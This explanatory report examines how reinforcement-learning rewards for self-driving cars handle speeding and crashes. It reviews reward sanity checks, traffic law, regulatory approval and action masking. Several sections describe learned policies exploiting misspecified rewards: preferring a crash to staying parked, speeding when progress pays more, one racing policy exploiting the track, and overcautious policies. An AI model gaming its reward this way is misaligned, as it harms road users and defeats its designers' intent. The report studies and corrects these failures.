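### When crashing beats staying parked

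A penalty can look large compared with the reward for a successful drive but still be too small when compared with not driving at all. Knox and colleagues tested for this with one of eight sanity checks that they applied to 19 publications, ten of which they studied in detail. In the 2023 journal version of their article, failing any of the first five checks counts as a fault in the reward, and failing the last three counts as a warning.

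| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes ("unsafe shaping") | 13 of 19 publications reward behaviour; none of the 8 studied in detail kept these terms apart from the true goal |
| Disagreement with people about which drive is better | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | No blatant case; one racing policy clung to the centre of the track |
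| Missing outcomes | 10 of 10 |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | 8 of 8 designers who described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 |

Under the roundabout reward, a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume a 125 m route and a constant speed of 5 m/s. A car that crashes halfway has driven for 125 steps and earned 625 points. It loses 12.5 points to a small time penalty, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving its lane, which leaves 601.5. A parked car incurs only the time penalty and ends on −50 at the 50-second limit. The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 661.5 points for the crash to score lower than parking.

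These totals are undiscounted, but discounting doesn't change their order. With the paper's discount factor, the crash is worth about 520 points and staying parked about −29.

One objection is that a policy rarely has to choose between a certain crash and staying parked. A successful drive under the same reward earns 1,225 points, so a policy that can drive safely should still do so. The ranking matters when success is uncertain. For that case, the third check calculates what share of trips must succeed for driving to score as much as staying parked. For a 2018 reward for crossing intersections, with 0.8 points for success, −1 for waiting and −10.1 for a crash, the share is 83%, so the reward favours driving even if one trip in seven ends in a collision.

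All nine rewards allowed a higher crash rate than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The strictest allowed about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

Raising the penalties is the obvious remedy, but a policy penalised heavily early in training may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. The problem is smaller for speeding, because the policy can avoid the penalty by slowing down and still make the trip.

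The second check can easily be adapted to speed limits by comparing the reward for a lawful drive with the reward for a faster one. One comparison is not enough, because under the flat penalty of Chen, Li and Tomizuka, a drive at 10 m/s earns less than a lawful one, as it should, but a drive at 20 m/s earns more.

The checks do not determine how large a speeding penalty should be. Knox and colleagues consider using the legal penalties, but fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit, and none of them accounts for harm to other people. They propose expressing every outcome in money instead. Some of the conversions already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life. Setting a speeding penalty this way would still require an estimate of how much risk each extra km/h adds on a given road.

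### Drivers trained with and without rules

In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) compared policies trained with and without penalties for breaking traffic rules. Forty simulated cars shared one policy on a network of 12 road sections and 9 intersections, without traffic lights. Each car could accelerate, brake or hold its speed, and change lanes. An episode lasted 500 steps of 0.2 time units, and the discount factor was 0.999. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

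The reward at each step was v/50, where v was the car's speed and 50 was the top speed. One group of policies also lost 1 point for each rule it was breaking. The rules were to drive no faster than 10 at intersections and just before them, to keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, and to use the right-hand lane when it was free. The other group trained without these penalties.

The policies trained with rules drove more slowly, crashed less, and varied less in average speed from car to car. Talamini and colleagues then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. Collisions kept rising with traffic when the cars had been trained without rules. They stayed much lower when the cars had been trained with rules, but beyond a certain density extra cars no longer increased the total distance travelled, because the network became congested. The rules affected only the reward during training,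 yet the cars trained with them stayed safer in these later runs, which used no reward.

With the intersection limit alone, a car could well earn more reward by racing through intersections, even though the penalty is large enough by the formula for flat penalties. Here a is 1/50 and k is 1, so by that formula speeding would increase the reward only above 60, and the cars cannot exceed 50. But the formula leaves out braking. A car that leaves one intersection at 10 can reach only about 16 before it must slow for the next, whereas a car that holds 50 is penalised briefly and earns full reward in between.

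The stopping-distance rule probably did more to slow the cars. When a driver sees no car ahead, the formula uses the maximum viewing distance of 50. Subtracting a car length of 7 leaves 43, so a driver breaks the rule above a speed of about 13 even on an empty road. As printed, the formula gives a threshold of about 3, because it multiplies by the braking rate when it should divide.

The experiment supports the broad claim that a package of rule penalties can make simulated traffic slower and safer, but it does not isolate the effect of a speed limit. The researchers switched all three rules on and off together and tried only weights of 0 and 1. They measured reward, speed and collisions, but not how often drivers broke each rule.

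Talamini and colleagues see an advantage in keeping rule-breaking possible, since a driver may need to break an overtaking rule to avoid a crash. They also argue that if a safety layer always replaces a driver's forbidden actions, the driver never learns the rules and may behave unpredictably without that layer.

### The case for graded penalties

The usual argument for a graded penalty is that a speeding car earns more as soon as it slows a little, which provides the learning signal described in the previous section. This holds for a linear penalty, but a quadratic one gives a strong signal far above the limit and almost none just above it. Other shapes give almost no signal far above the limit. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a speed reward that peaks at 1 point at 15 m/s and falls off above that as e^(−(v−15)²).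 At 16 m/s the car still earns 0.37 points, but at 18 m/s it earns 0.0001, and slowing to 17.9 m/s makes no useful difference.

The benefit of a detailed reward signal also depends on how much data each training update uses. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simple reward with that of Roach, which gives constant guidance on speed and position. With 256 samples per batch, the Roach reward led to a driving score of 34 and the simple one to 21. With 1,024 samples, the Roach score fell to 2 and the simple reward's rose to 38, because the policy trained on the Roach reward got stuck and did not drive at all on many routes. The two rewards differ in more than their speed terms, but the result suggests that more guidance is not always better.

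A second argument is that small excesses do less harm. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so a car has about 4% more energy at 51 km/h than at 50, and 96% more at 70. A penalty that grows with the excess reflects this, while a flat one gives a car that is already speeding no reason to stay close to the limit. This is the strongest argument for grading, but it concerns how a policy should rank breaches. It does not justify barely penalising the first km/h over the limit, as a quadratic penalty does. Adding a linear term with b greater than a keeps the steep growth and makes obeying the limit optimal again.

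Graded penalties also tolerate errors in measuring and controlling speed. A speedometer that reads 1 km/h low costs the car little under a graded penalty and the full amount under a flat one. But tolerance has its own cost. Suppose the car's actual speed scatters around its target. Raising the target by one unit earns a points in every step and, under a linear penalty, costs b points only in the steps when the car is above the limit. The best target is the one where these balance:

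$$\text{share of steps above the limit} = \frac{a}{b}$$

When b is twice a, as in the roundabout formula, the best policy spends half its time above the limit, though usually only slightly above it. Reducing that share to 1% requires a penalty 100 times as steep as the progress reward. Making b larger than a is enough to prevent speeding only if the car has perfect control.

Designers can instead handle errors by changing the limit in the formula. On our road, a quadratic penalty that starts at 47.2 km/h would put the best speed at 50 km/h. Rowe and colleagues raise the limit rather than lower it. Their reward sets it at the highest speed the human driver reached in the recorded drive, plus a tolerance. If that driver was speeding, the simulated car can speed too without a penalty.

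A simpler approach is to stop rewarding speed above the limit. *Beyond Policy Support* counts progress only up to the distance a car would cover at the limit, and multiplies it by a factor that can fall from 1 to 0.1 for poor speed behaviour. Extra speed then adds no reward, so even a small reduction in the factor makes speeding worse than driving at the limit. The 15 m/s reward in *Extensive Exploration* works similarly because it has no separate progress term and peaks at the target speed. Both designs can still fail if another reward term, such as an overtaking bonus, encourages speed.

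### Experiments that change the penalty

Few experiments vary the weight of a speeding penalty and then count the speeding. The closest is *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which trained a driving model to imitate recorded driving, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules from the UK Highway Code. The experiment retrained the policy with one rule at a time removed from the reward, using three random seeds for each version. Violations of Rule 125, on safe speed, rose only marginally when it was removed, while violations of Rule H rose from 0% to 6.1% when that rule was removed.

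The paper attributes the small effect on speed to imitation and the remaining safety terms. That is plausible, as the model already scored 0.92 out of 1 on safe speed after imitation alone and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The result suggests that a speeding penalty adds little when a policy starts by copying careful drivers. It is weaker evidence about a policy that learns from a progress reward alone, which may have nothing else to limit its speed. Removing a rule also tests only a weight of zero, so it cannot show how speeding changes as the weight rises.

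Increasing a penalty may not always help, as a test of reward weights on a different task shows. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), the policy has to avoid a collision while recovering from a skid in which the rear tyres lose grip. It succeeded in 81.8% of tests with the original weights. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Halving the progress weight also lowered it.

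Some current rewards give speeding a low priority. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a weight of 0.3 for exceeding the speed limit, 1.2 for driving off the road and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. The weights multiply different quantities, so the policy does not necessarily treat idling as about twelve times worse than speeding. Another term, with a weight of 1.75, penalises deviation from a target speed and may restrain the car more than the speeding penalty does.

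These predictions could be tested in a simulator with little compute. On a long, empty road, doubling the weight of a quadratic penalty should halve the average excess, while under a linear penalty the policy should switch abruptly from top speed to near the limit as b passes a. A useful test would be to train the same policy at several weights and report the share of time above the limit and the size of the excess. The same measurements would suit methods that adjust the weight during training.

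## What traffic law requires of automated vehicles

Driving at any speed above the legal limit is normally an offence, although the punishment grows with the excess. Self-driving cars must also satisfy approval rules, some of which require compliance with traffic law and others only a low risk of violations.

### How a speed limit works in law

In Great Britain, section 89 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 makes it an offence to drive faster than the limit, even at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone. The prosecution does not have to prove that the driver intended to speed or endangered anyone. The offence does not depend on how far the driver exceeds the limit, so in this respect the law resembles a flat penalty.

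The punishment is closer to a graded penalty. These are the standard German fines for cars in built-up areas, as revised in November 2021, applied to our 50 km/h road:

| Speed | Fine | Further consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 51–60 km/h | €30 | None |
| 61–65 km/h | €50 | None |
| 66–70 km/h | €70 | None |
| 71–75 km/h | €115 | 1 point |
| 76–80 km/h | €180 | 1 point |
| 81–90 km/h | €260 | 2 points, one-month driving ban |
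| 91–100 km/h | €400 | 2 points, one-month driving ban |

The fine rises in steps, so driving 1 km/h over the limit costs €30, the same as driving 10 km/h over. A quadratic penalty, by contrast, is almost zero for the first km/h and increases by more with each additional one. The points have no equivalent in a sum of rewards, because a German driver who collects eight loses the licence and cannot pay to keep it. The closest measure in training is ending the episode.

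England and Wales also combine the two shapes. Many drivers caught slightly above the limit pay a fixed £100 and receive three penalty points, or attend a course. If a case reaches court, the fine depends on income as well as speed. In a 30 mph zone, it starts at about half a week's income for speeds up to 40 mph and at one and a half weeks' income from 51 mph. The maximum fine is £1,000, or £2,500 on a motorway.

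Reward penalties are also applied more often than fines. A simulator that applies a penalty every 0.1 s penalises a car 100 times for speeding at 60 km/h for ten seconds, whereas a speed camera records one offence. The simulator can also detect every breach, which the police cannot. A designer who copies the fines into a reward will therefore not reproduce their deterrent effect. Paying a fine also does not make the offence legal.

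Police forces usually don't penalise drivers for slightly exceeding the limit. Guidance from the National Police Chiefs' Council suggests that officers start issuing penalties at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A driver at 32 mph has still committed an offence, and the guidance allows officers to act at lower speeds. Germany's usual allowance instead covers errors in the measuring device. The authorities deduct 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones, so a reading of 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone leads to no fine.

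Such a tolerance is meant to allow for measurement error, but in a reward it can raise the car's cruising speed. If the penalty starts at 53 km/h and is steep enough to deter faster driving, the car earns the most reward on an empty road by driving at 53 km/h. The reward by Rowe and colleagues, which places the threshold above the top speed of a recorded human driver, has a similar effect.

Human drivers also often travel somewhat slower than their speedometer shows, because UN Regulation No. 39 allows a speedometer to overstate the true speed but never to understate it. An automated car that measures its speed accurately and aims for exactly the speed limit doesn't have this margin.

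Some of California's speed limits, including the usual 25 mph in residential districts, are *prima facie*, which means a driver charged with exceeding one can avoid conviction by showing that the speed was safe in the conditions. This defence does not apply to the state's general 65 mph maximum.

German law also treats a speed limit as a maximum rather than a target. Drivers must adapt their speed to the road, the weather and visibility, and may not exceed 50 km/h in towns even in the best conditions. A symmetric reward, which penalizes driving below the limit as much as driving above it, conflicts with the duty to adapt speed in bad weather.

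### What the approval rules demand

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". Section 1 defines travelling legally as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament therefore accepted that an authorised vehicle might occasionally break a rule, but it set no numerical limit.

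The government is adding detail to the safety standard through a statement of safety principles. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten principles. The first says that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. It includes speed limits and does not mention any margin for exceeding them. Other principles call for action to avoid or minimise harm. The draft does not rank the principles, so it leaves open what a car should do if it can avoid harm only by breaking a rule.

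The tenth principle, which is directly relevant to how developers train policies, is that any data taken from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". A speed threshold copied from a recorded driver who was speeding would be hard to reconcile with this principle.

The Department for Transport also considered a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one, partly because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results. The draft sets no numerical limit on traffic violations either. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to the summary of the minister's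 timetable in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

Germany's rule is stricter in form. A July 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas. Section 1e requires such a car to be able to comply by itself with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. If it can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a *minimal-risk condition*, typically by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to the *technical supervisor*, a person who can approve one remotely.

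Suppose a stopped lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by illegally crossing a solid line. Under a soft rule, whether the car crosses depends on how the penalty for crossing compares with the reward for getting past. The German procedure instead requires the car to stop and let a person decide, which a penalty alone does not implement, however large it is.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets type-approval requirements for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles that operate in a predefined area. In type approval, an authority checks a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The regulation requires the driving system to obey the speed limits and traffic rules of the country where it operates. As adopted in 2022, it covered only vehicles produced in small series.

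The UN's rules are similar. Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, requires an active system to comply with local traffic rules. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h. In June 2026, a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was still awaiting adoption, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027. The draft calls for these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a structured safety case and report on how the driving system performs in service.

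California's deployment rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, require a manufacturer to certify that its technology is designed to comply with the state's vehicle code and local traffic rules, except where departing from them is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. This exception could cover speeding briefly to escape a collision, but it could not cover speeding to arrive earlier, even if a reward function made that the best choice.

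### Who answers for a violation

Approval rules specify what an automated vehicle must be able to do, and national or state law determines who is responsible when it breaks a traffic rule.

| Vehicle | Who answers |
|---|---|
| British self-driving car with a person able to take over | The company responsible for the authorised vehicle. The person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself |
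| British self-driving car with no such person | The company responsible for the vehicle and the licensed operator, each for its own duties |
| German car without a driver | The keeper, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer, each for its own statutory duties |
| German car with an automated mode and a driver | The driver remains the legal driver while the mode is active, but may turn attention away within limits |
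| Californian driverless car | The manufacturer, through notices to the state |
| Driver-assistance system in the United States | The human driver |

Britain replaces prosecution of the driver with regulation of the company. Under the 2024 Act, regulators can order a company to fix a problem or compensate people affected by it, and can impose financial penalties. Crash victims do not have to wait for that process, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first and then lets it try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

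Until recently, police in California had no way to cite a driverless car, because a traffic ticket requires a driver. In September 2025, San Bruno police stopped a driverless Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. From 1 July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike a speeding fine, the notice gets its force mainly from the department's power to suspend or restrict the permits the company needs to operate.

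A company's losses from speeding may therefore jump suddenly instead of rising smoothly with each breach. A hundred minor notices could have little effect until the department decides that they show a pattern, and the company could then lose far more than a hundred fines would cost. Neither a flat nor a graded penalty per step represents this jump.

### May an automated car ever speed or mount the pavement?

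The law excuses some breaches of traffic rules. British speed limits do not apply to police, fire and ambulance vehicles when obeying them would hinder their work. The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency. It also lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle. German law has a general defence for someone who commits a minor offence to avert a more serious and immediate danger. An automated vehicle would have to recognise the circumstances in which each exception applies, and encoding the exceptions is a separate problem.

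The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2018), the bodies that recommend changes to the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, asked the public whether automated vehicles should have similar freedom. TransportXtra's *Law review for automated vehicles* (2018) reported that the questions included whether such vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit "within tolerances" or edge through pedestrians. Another question was whether it would be acceptable to program a vehicle never to mount the pavement.

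A car that mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through breaks the rules rarely and for a specific reason, while a car that uses a speed tolerance may break them on every trip. The usual practical argument for a tolerance is that a car driving at exactly the limit may obstruct faster traffic and provoke overtaking. But software that plans to use a police tolerance would be speeding on purpose, and the tolerance is meant for drivers who fail to hold a speed precisely.

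The consultation drew 178 responses, according to PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions analysis of responses to automated vehicle consultation*. Writing for a road-safety group in *Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) Response to the Law Commissions*, Norbury took the strict position that automated vehicles should comply with traffic laws. Norbury added that they should make pedestrians and cyclists feel safe, for instance by not passing them closely or at speed.

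In *Answer to Consultation Question 40*, Bevan (2019) went beyond the question about never mounting the pavement and criticised the government for tying liability to the limited geographic reach of the Road Traffic Act. He pointed to the promise of independent travel for elderly and disabled people and of door-to-door deliveries.

The Commissions' final report, in January 2022, recommended that the government publish a safety standard that regulators could measure automated vehicles against. The Commissions had consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful human driver, a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and a level safer than the average human driver. According to the Department for Transport, respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions left the choice to the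 Secretary of State.

The 2024 Act that followed does not expressly allow a speed tolerance or expressly ban mounting the pavement. A developer who wanted either kind of exception would have to justify it under the general tests of safety and legality. The Highway Code gives some support for an emergency manoeuvre onto an empty pavement, but none for routine driving at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, because the police guidance does not change the limit.

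### What cars on the road do

The largest US investigation of rule-breaking by driving software concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened the investigation, which covered about 2.9 million vehicles, on 7 October 2025.

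NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, lists 58 incidents, including 14 with a crash or fire. It counts 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six crash reports, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the intersection, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem.

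The driver is legally responsible for all of this, so the investigation focuses on whether the system acts too suddenly for a driver to supervise it, and on what warnings it gives. A driver may catch a slow drift above the limit more easily than an unexpected lane change, but only if they watch the speed and object to it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, counted 62 complaints and defined the alleged defect by the system's response to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings". That wording would cover speed-limit signs, but the listed examples are red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. NHTSA did not name speeding among the violations, though it reserved the right to consider others.

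The complaints do not show how often FSD breaks a rule, because they come without figures for distance driven and many breaches go unreported. In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, and set a deadline of 19 January 2026 for the reply.

Whether a Tesla speeds under Full Self-Driving (FSD) depends partly on a setting. Tesla's owner's-manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five speed profiles. Only the default, Sloth, is defined by the speed limit. It keeps the car under the limit, or "at or below" it in a later version of the manual. Standard drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic, while Hurry and Mad Max are faster still. According to the manual, posted limits also help determine the car's speed in the other profiles, along with map data, the speed of other vehicles and past data from other Teslas, but it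 doesn't specify how far the car can exceed the limit.

Tesla previously let drivers set a "Max Speed Offset", which it described as the percentage above the detected limit that the car could drive when it needed to match traffic. According to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, the scroll wheel now selects a profile instead of a precise offset, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a review in Larry's World, objects that drivers can no longer choose the maximum.

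With a 10% offset, the driver and a regulator at least know that the car will go no faster than 55 km/h on our road, if it reads the limit correctly. A profile that follows traffic has no such published ceiling. If everyone else is driving at 60 km/h, matching them breaks the limit, and the speed of other drivers is not a general defence. None of this shows how Tesla trains the system, because the same behaviour could come from a reward, from imitation of human drivers or from a rule added after training.

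A robotaxi has no driver to choose the driving profile or accept the blame. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, three of them from social media, with no crashes. The agency is still deciding whether to investigate, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this a probe. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives the deadline for that decision as about 21 January 2027 and notes that videos from the service's launch in Austin in June 2025 showed cars above the limit.

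Four reports are too few to establish how common the behaviour is. An average over all driving time would be misleading here, because school-zone limits apply only at certain times and on short stretches of road. A car could break every one of them and still spend more than 99% of its driving time within the law.

Operators have changed their approach to speed limits. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, a software lead on the Google project that became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when other traffic was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. The following year, police stopped one of Google's small prototypes for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped those cars at 25 mph for safety.

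A good crash record does not show whether a fleet obeys speed limits either. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A fleet could achieve that while always keeping to the limit, or while exceeding it where the risk is low. To check compliance, regulators would need speed records matched to the limit in force at each place and time.

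### What a small rate of speeding amounts to

Suppose a policy exceeds the speed limit during 0.1% of its driving time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a car would speed for 36 seconds a day on average, for a daily fleet total of ten hours.

This might pass the British test, which requires the risk of infractions to be acceptably low, not zero. The result should depend on the severity and cause of the speeding as well as its rate. Ten hours at 1 km/h over the limit on motorways is far less serious than ten hours at 20 km/h over outside schools, and accidental overshoots are different from a policy that speeds whenever doing so increases its reward. The German and Californian standards concern what the car can do or what its designers intended. An occasional fault does not necessarily breach them, but a design that deliberately accepts speeding in return for progress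 is much harder to defend under either.

Approval does not make an automated vehicle's remaining traffic violations lawful. Where the law counts violations one by one, a company cannot defend against a particular notice or lawsuit by citing its fleet's average violation rate. Knowing that rate could also count against the company in a claim based on fault, since it shows that the company could foresee the violations. How courts will treat that evidence for a trained policy is largely untested.

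A company that claims its cars obey speed limits needs to say what it measured. "Within the limit 99.9% of the time" is an average that leaves out the largest excess, the roads involved and any tolerance applied before counting. Even if a car completes 1,000 independent test drives without speeding, the 95% upper bound on its rate of speeding is about 0.3% of drives. For a fleet that makes 20,000 similar trips a day, that result is still compatible with 60 speeding trips daily.

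## Enforcing the speed limit by restricting actions

In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, a 2023 paper from the Technical University of Munich, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues write that compliance with a simple traffic rule such as the speed limit "can be easily achieved by masking violating actions". They mention reward penalties as the alternative but note that penalties are not provably safe. Their own policy still learns the speed limit from a graded reward. For masking, they cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020), which removes dangerous lane changes rather than speeding.

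Masking is easy while the speed limit stays the same but harder where it drops, because a car cannot slow by 30 km/h in a tenth of a second.

### Masking the accelerator

Suppose the car on our 50 km/h road can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 2 m/s². One step of acceleration adds 0.72 km/h. Before each choice, the mask predicts the speed v + aΔt that every action would produce and removes the actions that end above the limit. "Accelerate" therefore disappears once the car is going faster than 49.28 km/h. If the network gave accelerating a probability of 60%, holding 30% and braking 10%, the software sets the first to zero and scales the others up to 75% and 25%. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with hard guarantees, write this as

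$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where φ is 1 for an action that the software has verified as safe in state s, and 0 for any other.

Computing the mask requires the current speed, the limit and the effect of each action, including effects the policy does not control. For example, "hold speed" can still take the car over the limit on a downhill stretch. If the limit is 50 km/h, the speedometer may read 1 km/h low and a slope may add 0.2 km/h in a step, the mask has to keep the measured speed at or below 48.8 km/h. Driving at 48.8 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds nearly two seconds per kilometre.

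A mask normally applies both in training and on the road, so the policy learns with the choices it will have when driving. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) masked steering angles in CARLA. They kept a fixed list of actions and blocked some entries without renumbering the rest. With renumbering, "action 0" could mean a different steering angle from one moment to the next, and the policy could not learn what it does.

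### A limit that drops from 80 to 50 km/h

Now let the car pass a 50 km/h sign at 80 km/h. Braking for one step brings it down to 79.3 km/h, so all three actions end above the new limit. The mask removes every one of them, and the formula above divides by zero. At 2 m/s² the car should have started braking much earlier:

$$d = \frac{v^2 - L^2}{2b} = \frac{22.2^2 - 13.9^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 75 \text{ m}$$

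That takes 4.2 seconds, or 42 steps. A mask that checks only the next step will miss it.

One solution is to turn the coming limit into a speed ceiling that falls as the car approaches the sign:

$$v_{\max}(d) = \sqrt{L^2 + 2bd}$$

The ceiling is 80 km/h at 75 m from the sign, 68 at 40 m, 59 at 20 m and 50 at the sign itself. An action passes the check only if it leaves the car under the ceiling. A car under the ceiling can always stay there by braking at b, because v² and the square of the ceiling both fall by 2b over each metre. The mask therefore always leaves at least one action available. If several signs are ahead, the lowest ceiling applies.

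The deceleration b has to be one the car can reliably achieve. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², the check has to cover the next 150 m.

All this assumes that the car registers the sign in time. The table shows what happens if it is still travelling at 80 km/h when it registers the sign.

| Distance to the sign | Speed at the sign, braking at 2 m/s² | Braking needed to comply in time |
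|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 50 km/h | 2.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 66 km/h | 3.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | 73 km/h | 7.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 77 km/h | 15 m/s² |

The last figure exceeds the 11.5 m/s² that the lane-changing study assumes as the maximum for a mid-size car. Taking half a second to recognise the sign uses up another 11 m. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. A shield can allow for a known delay by braking earlier, but not for a sign that a lorry hides until the last 10 m. The car will then break the limit whatever it does, and the software can only control how hard it brakes, given the traffic behind.

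### Speed caps, projection and shields

Some policies choose a target speed and let a conventional controller operate the pedals. The software can then enforce the limit by sending the controller the lower of the target speed and the ceiling. This requires the same information as a mask, plus the controller's maximum overshoot. If the overshoot can reach 2 km/h, the ceiling on our 50 km/h road must be 48 km/h.

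In *EvoPlan* (2026), the policy picks keywords, such as one that raises the target speed by a fixed amount and one that halves it. A set of rules, including speed caps for particular lanes, screens each choice. *HOPE* (2024), a parking planner, caps speed to avoid obstacles. It calculates the highest collision-free speed for each steering angle and limits the policy's chosen speed to that value.

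Designers can add a speed cap after training, because it only changes a value sent to the controller. Rowe and colleagues instead clip the simulated car's speed directly. If the limit fell from 80 to 50 km/h between two steps, this would amount to braking at 83 m/s², more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. A policy trained this way would have no reason to learn to slow down before a speed-limit sign.

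*Action projection* suits policies that choose any acceleration within a range. The software replaces a forbidden acceleration with the nearest allowed one. For the speed limit alone this is simple:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \min\left\{a,\; \frac{v_{\max} - v}{\Delta t}\right\}$$

At 49.8 km/h on our road, a requested acceleration of 2 m/s² becomes 0.56 m/s². A smoother version, based on a *control barrier function* from control engineering, limits the acceleration to k(L − v). With k at 0.5 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 1.4 m/s² when it is 10 km/h below the limit, but only up to 0.14 m/s² when it is 1 km/h below.

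Projection gets harder when the action also has to satisfy rules about steering and distance. The software then needs a model of the car's motion and has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, during training, on the road or both. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can leave this problem without a solution. They advise against projection unless a suitable controller already exists.

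A shield acts only after the policy has chosen an action, replacing that action if it is unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include masks and projections. Replacing an action can take less computation than masking, because a mask has to check every action while a shield only has to find one safe replacement. The replacement can be a random safe action or the output of a fixed controller.

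A shield can also be added to a trained policy without retraining it, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for highway merging. When the policy's choice would bring the car too close to another vehicle, the shield picks the action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. That action could be "accelerate", so a shield of this type would need a separate check for the speed limit.

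### Why systems keep a fallback ready

Even a check that looks far ahead may fail to find an acceptable action, for instance because another car cuts in, a sign appears late or the optimisation fails. Designers therefore prepare a fallback. In the lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, the fallback is a cruise control proven to keep a safe distance indefinitely. Before approving a manoeuvre, the software also checks that the car could brake fully at the end of it, although the car never drives this braking trajectory. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff apply similar braking checks to urban lane changes and intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*.

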